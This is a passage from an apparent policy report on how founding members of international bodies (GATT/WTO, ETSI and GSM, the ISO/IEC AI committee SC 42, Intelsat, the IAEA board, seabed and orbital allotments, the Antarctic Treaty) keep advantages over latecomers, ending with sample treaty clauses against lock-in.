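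Countries that voted with the United States at the United Nations also applied sooner. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of voting similarity raised the estimated chance of having applied by 23 percentage points in the first year of eligibility, and by up to 32 points later. Neither a country's openness to trade nor the share of its trade with members had a consistent effect.

The same pattern appeared after negotiations began, in a sample of 80 applicants, of which 62 had joined. An applicant whose voting similarity was 40 points higher on a 200-point scale was about 1.5 times as likely to finish in a given year. Japan's accession in 1955 shows how this could happen. The United States wanted its ally in GATT so much that it offered its own tariff cuts to members that made concessions to Japan.

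Davis and Wilf caution that their observational data cannot firmly establish causes. Governments that vote with the United States may resemble its allies in other ways that make membership attractive. Still, the results held during and after the Cold War and with different measures of political alignment, so they probably do not depend on one rivalry or one way of counting votes.

The two studies can both be right, since one examines what applicants must concede to join and the other examines when they join. A member's exporters want the applicant to open its market, while the member's foreign ministry may want the applicant admitted quickly. How hard the member bargains depends on which of them has more influence over its trade negotiators. A country with a valuable market and few friendly governments among the members is likely to face a long accession and have to make large concessions.

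### Whether demanding accessions bring larger trade gains

Demanding entry terms may do less harm if meeting them benefits the newcomer. *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations* (Allee and Scalera, 2012) uses data on all countries from 1950 to 2006 to compare members that joined early, those that entered automatically as former colonies, and those that went through rigorous negotiations. Countries that liberalised most to join had the largest increases in trade, especially in the first years of membership, while those that liberalised little or not at all gained no trade from joining.

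This makes sense if lower trade barriers produce the gains and membership alone does not. It also fits an argument that applicants' governments often make. Ethiopia's trade minister told the working party in November 2026 that membership would be a legally binding anchor for the country's reforms and protect them from reversal. A government that wants to reform may welcome tough demands from abroad, because it can tell domestic opponents that it has no choice.

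But trade may have grown for other reasons in countries that joined on strict terms. Pelc found that members ask the most of countries with the most promising markets, whose trade might have grown quickly anyway. Many of the countries that faced strict terms were also formerly communist economies, which were moving to market prices and finding new trading partners at the same time. Nor does the finding justify every demand. Lower tariffs can benefit the country that lowers them, whereas a special safeguard against Chinese exports only reduced what China gained.

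Economists dispute whether WTO membership raises trade at all. They usually test this with a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and other links. They check whether members trade more than the model predicts. In *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?*, Rose (2004) applied this method to 175 countries over about 50 years and found little difference between members and outsiders.

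Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a member. Many former colonies received GATT treatment for years without formally joining, so counting them as outsiders makes membership look less useful. Goldstein and co-authors (2007) counted them as participants and found a positive effect. Subramanian and Wei (2007) found large gains for the industrial countries that had cut their tariffs and little for developing members that had not, which agrees with Allee and Scalera's result.

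A deeper difficulty is that non-members benefit too. Suppose a country joins and lowers its tariffs for everyone, and its trade with members and its trade with non-members each rise from 100 to 150. Comparing the two groups would show no effect, even though trade had grown by half. Larch and co-authors (2025) therefore included sales within each country, so that they could measure the growth of international trade relative to domestic trade. They concluded that membership had large positive effects. The 2019 version of their study estimated that it had raised trade between members by 171 percent, and trade between members and non-members by 88 percent.

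The later methods are better suited to the question, and they suggest that Rose's result came from the comparison it used. Their results also help explain why some governments were slow to apply. On the 2019 figures, trade between two members grew about 44 percent more than trade between a member and an outsider (2.71 divided by 1.88). That is a substantial benefit, but non-members received much of the increase without accepting any obligations.

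### Softer terms for the poorest countries

In December 2002, WTO members adopted guidelines to make accession easier for least developed countries. They promised restraint in asking for concessions, taking into account what existing members at the same level of development had accepted. They also offered more time and technical help. In 2012 they added numerical benchmarks, including average tariff ceilings of 50 percent for farm products and 35 percent for most other goods.

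No least developed country had joined under Article XII before the guidelines. Nine joined between 2004 and 2016, and two more in 2024. The guidelines may have helped, but they came too late to have changed much for the first two, Nepal and Cambodia, which had been negotiating since 1989 and 1994 and won approval in 2003. The nine accessions were also slow, taking an average of 12 years and six months, compared with nine years and four months for other applicants. The WTO attributes this mainly to the number of legal reforms involved and the shortage of officials and money to carry them out.

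The terms were easier than those for richer applicants but much harder than those of the poorest original members, the comparison named in the guidelines.

| Average commitment | Poorest original members | The nine later entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of goods with a tariff ceiling | 53.7 percent | 99.6 percent |
| Tariff ceiling | 65.2 percent | 22.4 percent |
| Types of services covered | 20 | 87 |

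The benchmarks of 2012 do not seem to have protected applicants either. After adopting them, members approved the terms of four of the nine. Average tariff ceilings were 13.5 percent for Afghanistan, 18.8 percent for Laos, 21.1 percent for Yemen and 26.7 percent for Liberia, all well below the lower benchmark. Laos had settled most of its terms before the benchmarks existed, and some of these governments may also have wanted low ceilings to support their own reforms. But the guidelines left each member free to keep asking for more concessions and to withhold its consent, so an applicant in a hurry had little reason to insist on them. Members would lose that power if any state that met published criteria could join.

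### Whether a rising price makes states join sooner

The countries that joined the WTO first got the easiest terms. Such an advantage can encourage countries to join early only if governments know in advance that the terms will get harder and are able to join before they do. Many were not able to. Fourteen of the 38 members that joined under Article XII, including Ukraine and Kazakhstan, were not independent states before the 1990s, so harder terms for latecomers could not have made them apply any earlier.

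Other governments delayed even when entry was easy. Former colonies could join GATT without negotiating, but some took much longer than others. Mexico had nearly completed its talks in 1979 when its president broke them off to show independence from the United States, and it joined seven years later. Davis and Wilf also tested whether countries applied sooner as a larger share of the world's states became members, which should have made staying out a greater disadvantage. The estimated effect was in that direction but was not statistically significant.

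The record better fits another explanation, that existing members ask for what they can get. Pelc finds that entry terms depend on the value of an applicant's market. This is hard to explain if the terms reward early applicants, because a small country and a large one that apply on the same day should then get about the same terms. But members have also repeatedly let allies in on easy terms, so it would be more accurate to say that Article XII gives members bargaining power, which they use for commercial or political purposes as they choose.

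Members have a reasonable answer to the charge of extraction. A newcomer immediately benefits from tariff cuts that members exchanged with one another over decades, so it is fair to ask for a comparable contribution. WTO rules also cover far more than GATT's did, including services and intellectual property, and part of what applicants promise is simply to follow those rules. These reasons justify asking China for lower tariffs than it had in 1986, but not asking Laos for a tariff ceiling less than a third as high as the average for the poorest original members.

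None of the three studies tests whether governments joined sooner to avoid harder terms. The best evidence comes from the last two years of GATT. More than fifteen states used the sponsorship route in 1993 and 1994, four of them in December 1994, just before it closed. Those four (Guinea, Djibouti, Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands) had all been independent for at least 16 years. The closing date is a plausible reason they joined when they did, but governments had also just concluded the agreements that created the WTO. Those agreements made membership more valuable, and only governments already in GATT could become original members.

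The Solomon Islands joined without negotiations on 28 December 1994. Its neighbour Vanuatu, also a former colony, applied in July 1995 and became a member in August 2012. Vanuatu caused part of that 17-year delay itself by setting its application aside for several years after 2001, but it could have avoided negotiations altogether by joining seven months earlier. If tougher terms for latecomers did hurry any countries into the trading system, they were probably small states like these, which faced a known deadline and could join without negotiations until it passed.

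## Early members' advantages in standards bodies

Standards bodies rarely have to penalise outsiders or pay anyone to join. A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets different companies' products work together or be tested in the same way. It usually becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, and the companies that help write it can steer it towards technology they already own. The GSM mobile phone standard shows how large this advantage can be, and that it can fade when the technology changes.

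### Why companies join without being compelled

Suppose adopting a standard costs a manufacturer 4, and each other company that adopts it makes the standard worth 0.5 more to that manufacturer by bringing more compatible products and customers. Adopting is profitable once more than eight others have done so, and each further adopter adds another 0.5 to the profit. A company that stays out gets none of this benefit, so it has little reason to free ride.

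Anyone can buy a published standard and follow it without joining the body that writes it or sending engineers to years of meetings. Companies attend mainly to influence the text. If two radio techniques work equally well and the body chooses the one a company has already built its products around, that company avoids a redesign while its rivals have to change their products. If it also owns patents on that technique, every other manufacturer may have to pay for a licence. The Carnegie Endowment lists both the head start and the patent revenue among the reasons standards matter to technology competition.

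### Formal bodies and consortia

The best-known formal bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, one per country. In an ISO committee, each participating member has one vote, while observers can comment but not vote. A company takes part through its national body.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is also a formal body, but it admits companies directly. Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari (2011) report in *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims* that a member's voting weight there could range from 1 to 45, depending on its membership fee, which depended on its telecommunications revenue.

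Consortia are private groups of companies that set their own rules, and many sell different levels of influence. The Bluetooth Special Interest Group, which controls the short-range wireless standard, has three membership tiers. Adopters pay no annual fee and may use the finished specifications. Associates can read drafts, join working groups and compete for a few board seats with two-year terms. Around 2020, Associates paid $7,500 a year if their revenue was below $100 million and $35,000 otherwise. They also paid $4,000 to register each product, while Adopters paid $8,000, so a large company that registered nine products a year saved money by upgrading.

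Promoters, the top tier of members in the Bluetooth Special Interest Group, each hold a board seat and a vote for as long as they remain Promoters. Ericsson, Intel, Nokia and Toshiba have been Promoters since they founded the group with IBM in 1998. Their position resembles a permanent council seat in a treaty body, but the Promoters have also admitted Microsoft, Apple and Google, whose products are nearly essential to the standard.

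### How a few companies came to lead GSM

In the early 1980s, European countries were building incompatible analogue phone networks. The operators came to prefer a single digital standard because it would make equipment cheaper and let customers use their phones abroad, according to Dupuis (2007) in *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation*. Manufacturers took longer to agree, and as late as 1983 French and German companies proposed a new analogue standard.

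On 7 September 1987, the operators then signed a memorandum in Copenhagen, promising to base their next networks on the agreed standard and to open them in 1991. This gave manufacturers a reason to invest, because they now knew that equipment built to the standard would have customers. There were fifteen signatories according to Ericsson's *All agreed*, and fourteen according to Temple's *GSM MOU* (2007). The British government's announcement, the Department of Trade and Industry's *Pan-European Cellular Radio Operators* (1987), described a detailed timetable for buying and building the networks.

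Public policy also created much of the early demand for GSM. A European directive reserved radio frequencies for it, and governments licensed competing operators to use the standard, steps that a purely private consortium could not have taken.

The drafters of the GSM mobile phone standard had worried that a single patent holder might block it. Bekkers, Verspagen and Smits (2002), in *Intellectual property rights and standardization*, built a database from patent statistics and manufacturers' declarations to ETSI. They found that GSM nonetheless contained about 140 essential patents, meaning patents that nobody can avoid using when making a GSM product. The American company Motorola held the most.

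Motorola would not license everyone on the operators' terms, and instead exchanged licences with a few large competitors. Temple recalls that the operators tried to equalise patent terms between companies but did not entirely succeed, and that such exchanges effectively shared the technology among the main European suppliers. According to Tech Insider's *Motorola and Nokia Sign GSM Licensing and Certification Agreement*, Motorola's 1993 agreement with Nokia also let operators combine Motorola's radio equipment with Nokia's switches, and Nokia expected it to make GSM more attractive to operators and so enlarge the market.

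Cross-licensing puts newcomers at a disadvantage even if every patent holder charges a modest price. Suppose five companies each ask for 2 percent of the price of a phone. If they exchange licences for free, none of them pays, while a newcomer without patents owes 10 percent, or $30 on a $300 phone. Bekkers and West (2006), in *The effect of strategic patenting on cumulative innovation in UMTS standardization*, describe the GSM patents as a source of revenue for a small group and a high barrier to later entrants.

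By 1996 Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens, Motorola and Alcatel together had about 85 percent of the market for GSM networks and phones. All five had exchanged licences, but they had other advantages too. Ericsson and Nokia had supplied the Nordic countries' analogue network since 1981. Siemens and Alcatel had long sold equipment to the national operators in Germany and France. Japanese manufacturers, which might have been strong rivals, were busy with a separate digital standard at home.

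Patent holdings also match market shares poorly. Ericsson led in network equipment with relatively few essential patents, while Philips had more and remained a minor supplier. The patents therefore seem to better explain who could enter the market cheaply than who succeeded in it.

The early lead also did not last. Huawei was founded in China in the year the operators signed their memorandum, and it had no part in designing GSM. A patent analysis reported by MLex (2026) finds that Huawei now has influence across the core, mandatory parts of mobile standards, including those that two of the main radio working groups develop. Temple puts the natural investment cycle for a mobile network at 10 to 12 years. Each new generation reopens some technical choices, which gives latecomers an opportunity they do not have under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its fixed cut-off date.

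A new generation of a standard can also make entry more expensive. Bekkers and West counted 1,227 patents that 42 companies had declared essential to UMTS, the third-generation successor to GSM. That was almost nine times the number for GSM. A latecomer such as Huawei could afford to build a large patent portfolio of its own, but a small manufacturer cannot.

### Whether taking part causes influence

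A company could own many essential patents because it sat on the right committees or because it had the best technology. In a 2011 study, Bekkers and colleagues tried to separate these explanations for W-CDMA, the radio technology used in UMTS. They compared American patents that companies claimed were essential with a random sample of patents from the same years and technical fields. They measured each patent's technical value by how many later patents cited it, adjusted for its age.

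| Average | 691 patents claimed as essential | 8,859 other patents |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted citations | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Owner's voting weight at ETSI | 27.9 | 12.0 |
| Standards projects the owner supported | 16.2 | 7.3 |

Both explanations have some support, but involvement was a stronger predictor than citations. After adjusting for research spending, company size and other characteristics, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of projects a company supported was associated with 76 percent higher odds that it claimed a given patent as essential, compared with 34 percent for a one-standard-deviation increase in citations. Voting weight gave a similar result.

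The way committees work plausibly explains early members' advantage. Participants settle most technical choices by consensus, which in practice means that nobody keeps objecting. An engineer who lets a rival's patented idea through can expect the same tolerance later, and companies that send nobody to the meetings get no such favours.

Selection must still explain some of the association. Baron, Li and Nasirov (2019), in *Why Do R&D-Intensive Firms Participate in Standards Organizations*, found that companies that spend more on research are more likely to take part. The 2011 figures also suggest selection. In the simplest model, supporting more projects went with 148 percent higher odds, about twice the effect in the fully adjusted model, although missing data also made that model's sample smaller. Citations are also an imperfect measure of merit. The patents were only those that companies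 themselves declared essential, and active members may simply know better which ones to declare.

Two further findings suggest that a company's share of essential patents depends on more than attendance. Rosa estimates in *Cooperation and Competition* that when a company works alongside others whose expertise is 1 percent more similar to its own, it claims 1.3 percent fewer essential patents, presumably because they compete to supply the same parts of the standard. Qualcomm owned more than a quarter of the patents claimed as essential to W-CDMA, largely because the standard used a radio technique that Qualcomm had pioneered. Taking part probably increases a company's share, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

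The evidence that chairing a committee gives a country an advantage is weaker still. ITIF's *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023) acknowledges that a chair can shape the agenda and the order of speakers, but argues that holding such posts does not amount to having power. This is reasonable for decisions that need consensus, since a biased chair still has to overcome objections. A chair probably has more influence over what a committee never discusses, but that influence is harder to study.

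### How standards reach countries that were absent

International standards are normally voluntary, but WTO law gives them some force. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that sets compulsory technical rules for goods must base them on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. If it follows the standard for a legitimate purpose, such as safety, other members have to presume that its rule does not restrict trade unnecessarily. A government that departs from a standard may therefore have to justify its rule, even if it had no part in writing the standard.

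Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight years after it is written. In 1978 the United Nations' food standards body adopted a voluntary standard that let sellers call several species "sardines" if they added a qualifier such as "Pacific". The European Union later reserved the name for a single species, found mainly in European waters. Peru, which canned a Pacific species, challenged the rule at the WTO and won in 2002. The standard and the European rule both predated the WTO, but the Appellate Body still applied a 1994 treaty's requirement that countries base such rules on international standards.

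The founders of a standards body give up a legal advantage if they keep others out. In a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a standard counts as international only if the body behind it is open to every WTO member on non-discriminatory terms. The body that defined "dolphin-safe" admitted new members by invitation, so its definition did not qualify. A closed group of AI companies or allied governments could still write a successful standard, but other countries would have no WTO duty to use it.

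This duty doesn't cover all AI systems, because the agreement applies only to goods, such as a medical device that contains an AI system. A model that customers use over the internet is more likely to count as a service, which falls under different rules.

### Licensing, disclosure and open membership

After the conflict over GSM, ETSI developed a patent policy that most other standards bodies have since copied in some form. Members must make a reasonable effort to disclose patents that might be essential to a standard. ETSI then asks their owners to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. If an owner refuses, ETSI tries to design around the patent, and if that fails, it stops work on the standard or withdraws it. Companies outside ETSI can also claim a licence on these terms, so the policy protects latecomers as well as members.

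The main weakness of the promise to license patents on reasonable terms is that nobody has defined "reasonable". Charges that are reasonable for each patent can add up to an absurd total. If the owners of all 1,227 patents declared for UMTS had each asked for 0.05 percent of the price of a phone per patent, a manufacturer would have owed 61 percent of the price. The promise also doesn't undo the effect of cross-licensing, since a company that trades licenses to its own patents spends less cash than one that has none.

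When patent holders and manufacturers cannot agree on royalties, courts have to decide, and the choice of court may affect who benefits. MLex notes that in 2023 a court in Chongqing set worldwide royalty rates for Nokia's mobile patents in a dispute with the Chinese phone maker OPPO. A country that was late to invent the technology but has a large manufacturing industry can thus gain some influence over the price of early members' patents.

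The World Wide Web Consortium has a stricter rule that requires its members to license essential patents for free. This removes the newcomer's disadvantage but offers little to companies that rely on royalties. In 2015 the IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standard, tightened its licensing policy in favour of the companies that use patents. Bonani (2023) estimates that affected companies then reduced their standard-related patenting by 40.4 percent relative to similar companies. The effect on newcomers would depend heavily on whether the affected companies invented less for IEEE standards or only stopped filing patents of little value.

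Patent disclosure lets a committee see what a technical choice will cost before making it. But the declarations are the companies' own claims, and it is safer for a company to declare too many patents than too few. In 2010 the chair of ETSI's patent committee warned that companies might complicate a standard just to get their patents into it. Disclosure cannot prevent this when most of the committee's participants are doing the same.

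Open membership removes the formal barrier to entry, but countries must still pay to send experts to meetings for years. Rotating the chair is meant to stop any one country from keeping control, but it can achieve little if the new chair comes from the same country as the last, as happened in the main AI committee.

### Who leads the AI standards committees

ISO and IEC run their AI work through a joint committee called SC 42, created in 2017. Wael William Diab of the United States has chaired it from the start, and ISO lists his current term as ending at the end of 2027. The American national body, ANSI, also provides the secretariat.

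Five working groups draft most of the committee's own standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) shows that Ireland leads the groups on foundational standards and trustworthiness, the United States leads the group on data, Japan applications, and China computing methods. Earlier lists of officers, published by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), show that the data, applications and computing groups had each replaced their leader with someone from the same country. In the applications and computing groups, the new leader had previously been the group's secretary. Only the foundational group had passed to another country, from Canada to Ireland.

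The United States holds the committee's chair, its secretariat and one working group, while China holds only one working group, so these posts do not support the idea that China has taken over. China did host the committee's first meeting, in Beijing in 2018, and has moved from adopting global standards to shaping them, according to Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*. The Carnegie Endowment is similarly sceptical that China has taken over standards bodies in general.

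Countries can easily join late. Between December 2020 and September 2025, SC 42 grew from 31 participating members to 49, and from 16 observers to 26. About a third of the member countries are developing ones. Leadership has spread less. The officers in the 2025 plan came from ten countries, of which only China and South Africa were developing countries. South Africa's expert jointly leads a group on language processing on behalf of a partner committee. Most of the newer countries among the ten also lead joint groups, which SC 42 sets up with other committees. Newcomers who want a post may therefore do better to propose a new group than to wait for a post in an existing one.

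Countries that join late also inherit standards that others have written. By September 2025 the committee had published 40, including a common vocabulary and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, against which auditors already certify companies. A country that dislikes a definition in them has to persuade the other members to reopen it. But another 61 projects were under way, 17 of them added in the previous year, and the new subjects included testing AI systems and reporting AI incidents. A country that joined in 2025 could therefore still help write much of the material on safety.

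A vote in SC 42 does not give a country a vote in JTC 21, the other important AI committee, which belongs to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. JTC 21 is writing standards that companies will be able to use to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The two committees cooperate on many projects, but only European national bodies vote in JTC 21. An Asian or African country could therefore have the same vote as Germany in the international committee but no vote on the standards its exporters most need to follow.

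## Preventing early advantages from becoming permanent

Each new generation of mobile phone technology reopens choices that favoured the early leaders, but a treaty's terms are regularly reopened only if its drafters provide for it. Drafters have tried setting a date for renegotiation, reserving seats for whichever states are currently most advanced, setting aside resources for latecomers, and letting latecomers earn a vote. Renegotiation has the best record, although the evidence comes mainly from one case, the satellite organisation Intelsat.

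### A date for renegotiation: Intelsat

In 1964 the United States led the West in communications satellites and was the only Western country that could launch them. Other governments wanted a share in a global satellite system but did not want the United States to control it indefinitely. They agreed on temporary terms, published in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

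Each of the 19 founding members had a quota, which set its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The United States had 61 percent, Britain had 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany had 6.1 percent each. Comsat, a private American company, held the American share and managed the system.

When a new member joined, everyone else's quota shrank in proportion, but all later members together could receive no more than 17 percent, so the American share would stay above half however many countries joined (61 × 0.83 is about 50.6). Major decisions needed votes totaling at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's, so the United States could block them but could not make them alone. If members failed to agree within 60 days on certain urgent matters, such as a launch, the margin fell to 8.5 points. That was just above Britain's quota, so the two largest members still needed a third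 member's support.

The agreement also set a timetable for replacing its interim terms. Its governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had three months to convene a conference. The parties were to aim for new terms by January 1970. But the interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so delay favoured the United States.

Negotiations took more than two years. The permanent agreement came into force on 12 February 1973 (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, 1981), three years after the target date.

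| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of each member's share | Negotiated quota | Actual use of the satellites, recalculated regularly |
| American vote | 61 percent at first, never less than about 50.6 | At most 40 percent, and roughly a quarter by the 1980s |
| Major decisions | Votes exceeding the largest member's by 12.5 points | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
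| Manager | Comsat | Comsat under a six-year contract, then Intelsat's own staff |

Because INTELSAT linked investment shares to use, members did not have to renegotiate them each time a country's traffic grew. The INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969) include a proposal to adjust the shares periodically according to use, which would also give new members a share based on their own use.

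The United States could have prevented the change. The permanent agreement needed acceptance by two-thirds of the interim parties, and those parties had to hold two-thirds of the quotas. The United States probably accepted because it wanted to keep other countries in a single global system, which bought most of its equipment from American companies. France and West Germany were already developing their own satellite. A smaller share also reduced what the United States had to pay, and it remained by far the largest member. The timetable obliged the American government to host the talks while other members could still build separate systems, though it did not create America's motives for accepting.

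Despite American dominance, nearly 50 governments had signed or acceded by early 1966, though many may simply have wanted the service. The Soviet Union stayed outside and in 1971 founded a rival, Intersputnik, in which each member had one vote.

### Seats for the most advanced: the nuclear agency's board

The International Atomic Energy Agency's board of governors approves safeguards agreements and can report violations to the Security Council. The agency's 1957 statute reserved board seats for the five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of raw materials such as uranium, and for the most advanced member in each region that the five did not cover. The outgoing board chooses these members every year, so a country that falls behind should lose its seat to one that has overtaken it.

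Countries that received designated seats on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board early have rarely lost them. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) lists the holders at several dates. The ten states chosen in 1957 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan) all held designated seats again in 1973. West Germany and Italy had joined them, but only after an amendment created more seats. China received another new seat in 1984. During a review of the board that began in 1969, the United States itself observed that the existing holders were in effect permanent members.

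There has been some turnover. Argentina had replaced Brazil by 1963, and in 1977 the board chose Egypt instead of South Africa because of apartheid, not because South Africa's nuclear industry had declined. South Africa later returned.

Most of the leading nuclear countries of 1957 are still among the leaders, so stable membership does not prove favouritism. It is harder to explain why South Korea, which has one of the world's largest fleets of reactors, has had to reach the board through elections, while Australia has held a reserved seat since 1957 without ever having a nuclear power station. Defenders of Australia's seat can point to its uranium, which counts under the statute.

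The board can keep making such choices because members have never agreed on how to measure "most advanced". In 1982 Spain proposed giving the reserved seats to the members with the greatest nuclear generating capacity, as verified by the agency. It expected 20 members to qualify in 1983 and 23 by 1987. Governments discussed versions of the plan for years without adopting it. In 1988 a working group compared six ways of dividing the seats, including by population, research capability and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s a group of experts largely agreed on a list of criteria but not on how to weight them, and by then every government could work out which weights would give it a seat.

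In 1997 the board's chairman proposed abolishing the "globally advanced" category and dividing its seats among the regions, according to an IAEA document. This proposal also failed. In 1999 members approved an amendment that would enlarge the board from 35 seats to 43 but raise the number of reserved seats from 13 to 18.

Even that amendment is not in force. It needs acceptance by two-thirds of the agency's members, a number that rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 by 2025 as new members joined. Only 68 had accepted by then. The amendment also requires a list assigning every member to a region, approved by 90 percent of those voting. No such list exists, partly because Arab states oppose placing Israel in the Middle Eastern group. No single holder of a reserved seat can veto the amendment, so the main obstacles are inertia and the unrelated dispute over Israel's regional group.

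The board has become less representative. It had seats for 23 of 60 members (38 percent) in 1957 and now has seats for 35 of about 180 (19 percent). Twelve members cannot stand for election because they belong to no regional group. Kazakhstan was in that position for more than 30 years. In 2025 it announced that it would compete with the Philippines for a seat, and the Far East group then admitted it.

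### Reserved shares: seabed sites

By 1982, when governments concluded the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, companies and state agencies from a few countries had already spent heavily on exploring the deep ocean floor for nodules rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. A resolution adopted with the convention rewarded these "pioneer investors" but limited what they could keep.

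An investor qualified as a pioneer by spending at least $30 million before 1983, or before 1985 if it came from a developing country. It then had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. A commission reserved one part for developing countries and for the Enterprise, a planned international mining company. The investor received exclusive rights to explore the other. Because the investor did not know which part it would get, it had little reason to make one better than the other.

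A pioneer's area could not exceed 150,000 square kilometres, and the pioneer had to give up half of that area within eight years. It would lose its status if its government failed to ratify the convention within six months of being told that the pioneer's application to mine was pending, although the authority's council could extend the deadline once. A pioneer could keep its rights by moving to the sponsorship of a country that had joined. The reward therefore compensated investors for their spending and encouraged governments to join the convention.

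Some of the reserved sites did reach other countries. The seven registered pioneers contributed sites, as did later contractors. The International Seabed Authority (2024) reports that seven contractors sponsored by developing countries have received 502,411 square kilometres, just over a third of the area reserved for nodules. But one of these contractors is a Chinese state company, and some of its area came from the half that an earlier Chinese pioneer had given up, so China now holds sites from both halves.

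Companies from rich countries have also gained access to the reserved areas. According to Greenpeace's report *Deep Trouble*, North American and European parent companies sought access through arrangements with small island states. The companies included DeepGreen of Canada, DEME of Belgium and the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Greenpeace campaigns against seabed mining, but the arrangements are plausible because a small island state can hardly finance deep-sea exploration alone. The island may still benefit from such a partnership, depending on its share of the profit.

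The authority later weakened the rule for other kinds of deposit, because applicants struggled to collect enough data to identify two sites of equal value. Applicants for these deposits can instead offer the Enterprise a future stake in a joint venture. Every applicant for one kind, polymetallic sulphides, has chosen this option, so there are no reserved sulphide sites.

The system now faces competition from the United States, which never joined the convention. In 2025 The Metals Company, as DeepGreen is now called, applied for American permission to mine in international waters. The areas it applied for may overlap with those the authority licensed to its Nauruan subsidiary, according to DLA Piper's *Deep sea mining uncovered part three* (2025). RNZ's *Nauru could earn millions after backing US deep sea mining pathway* (2025) reports that Nauru, which obtained its site from the reserve,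 has supported the American route.

Setting aside a share of a resource for countries that join an agreement late does little good if a powerful country outside the agreement can license the same resource to someone else. In seabed mining, the areas claimed under American law now rival those licensed by the International Seabed Authority in size, according to *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (The Maritime Executive). *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company expected an American decision by mid-December.

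### Reserved shares: satellite orbits

A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above the same point on the equator. Satellites in this orbit that use the same frequencies must keep some distance apart to avoid interference, so good positions are scarce. Under the rules of the International Telecommunication Union, the first country to register a position and frequencies generally gets protection from interference, and later applicants have to work around it.

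By the 1970s, many developing countries feared that the best orbital positions would be gone before they could afford satellites. Conferences of the International Telecommunication Union responded with plans that reserved positions and frequencies for each country. A 1977 plan covered television broadcasting in most of the world, and a 1988 plan covered some other communications and gave every country at least one position. Countries continued to register most other frequencies on a first-come basis.

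The plans preserved a legal opportunity for latecomers, but many countries have never used their allotments. A country with an allotment still has to pay for a satellite, and an allotment planned decades in advance may not suit the technology or the market by the time the country is ready. Allotments can also leave capacity idle that another country could have used.

First-come registration rewards anyone who files a claim early. In the late 1980s Tonga, with about 100,000 people, claimed 16 orbital positions for satellites, far more than it needed. After other countries protested, it kept fewer and leased some to foreign operators. The International Telecommunication Union now requires countries to start using a registered position within seven years. In 2019 it added deadlines for large groups of satellites in lower orbits. An operator must have 10 percent of its satellites in place within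 two years of the end of the seven-year period, half within five years and all within seven, or it loses some of its rights.

Such deadlines prevent a country from holding a position without using it, but they do not help a country that cannot yet afford a satellite. Protecting latecomers therefore also requires a reserve, and probably money to help them use it.

### Earned votes: the Antarctic Treaty

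Twelve states that had taken part in Antarctic research in 1957 and 1958 negotiated the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Any member of the United Nations can accede, but only "consultative parties" take part in decisions. The original twelve have this status permanently. A state that accedes later has it only while it conducts "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, such as setting up a station or sending an expedition.

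This has opened the group to newcomers. Poland was the first to qualify, in 1977, and by 2014 another 16 states had done so, including Brazil, India and China. Newcomers with a vote then outnumbered the founders 17 to 12. Many qualified in the 1980s, when Malaysia and other countries were criticising the treaty at the United Nations as an exclusive club and the consultative parties were negotiating rules for mining. The criticism and the mining talks gave other states a reason to seek a vote and the founders a reason to admit them.

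The research requirement makes a state contribute before it gains influence, but it can also encourage contributions that serve little other purpose. A country that wants a vote may build a station where access is easy, next to several others, even if it could do better research by sharing one. Members have since interpreted the rule more flexibly. The Netherlands, for instance, obtained a vote in 1990 without its own station.

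The requirement also treats old and new members unequally. Belgium, one of the original twelve, closed its station in 1967 and did not open another until 2009, but it never risked losing its vote. A later member that stopped doing research for four decades could have lost its vote.

The Antarctic Treaty's consultative parties decide by consensus whether an applicant has done enough research in Antarctica to join them, so any one of them can block an application. In 2024 they failed to agree on applications from Canada and Belarus, amid divisions over Russia's war in Ukraine. Canada has a long record of polar research, so the disagreement wasn't only about the applicants' scientific work.

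Any consultative party to the Antarctic Treaty has been able to request a review conference since 1991, but none is known to have done so. The states without a vote have more reason to want a conference, but they cannot request one. Intelsat's members, by contrast, had to hold their conference whether or not the largest member wanted it.

### Drafting rules against lock-in

These cases suggest replacing promises to reconsider a privilege with rules that change it unless members decide otherwise. The wording in the table is illustrative.

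| Subject | Weak clause | Stronger clause |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' extra votes | Members will review them after ten years | They fall by a fifth of the original number each year from year six and end in year ten |
| Reserved seats | The council chooses the most advanced members | Seats go to the members that score highest on a published measure, recalculated every three years |
| Admission | Members admit new states on agreed terms | A state joins 90 days after an independent panel confirms that it meets the listed conditions |
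| Amendments | They take effect when two-thirds of all members accept them | They bind everyone after a year unless one-third of members object |

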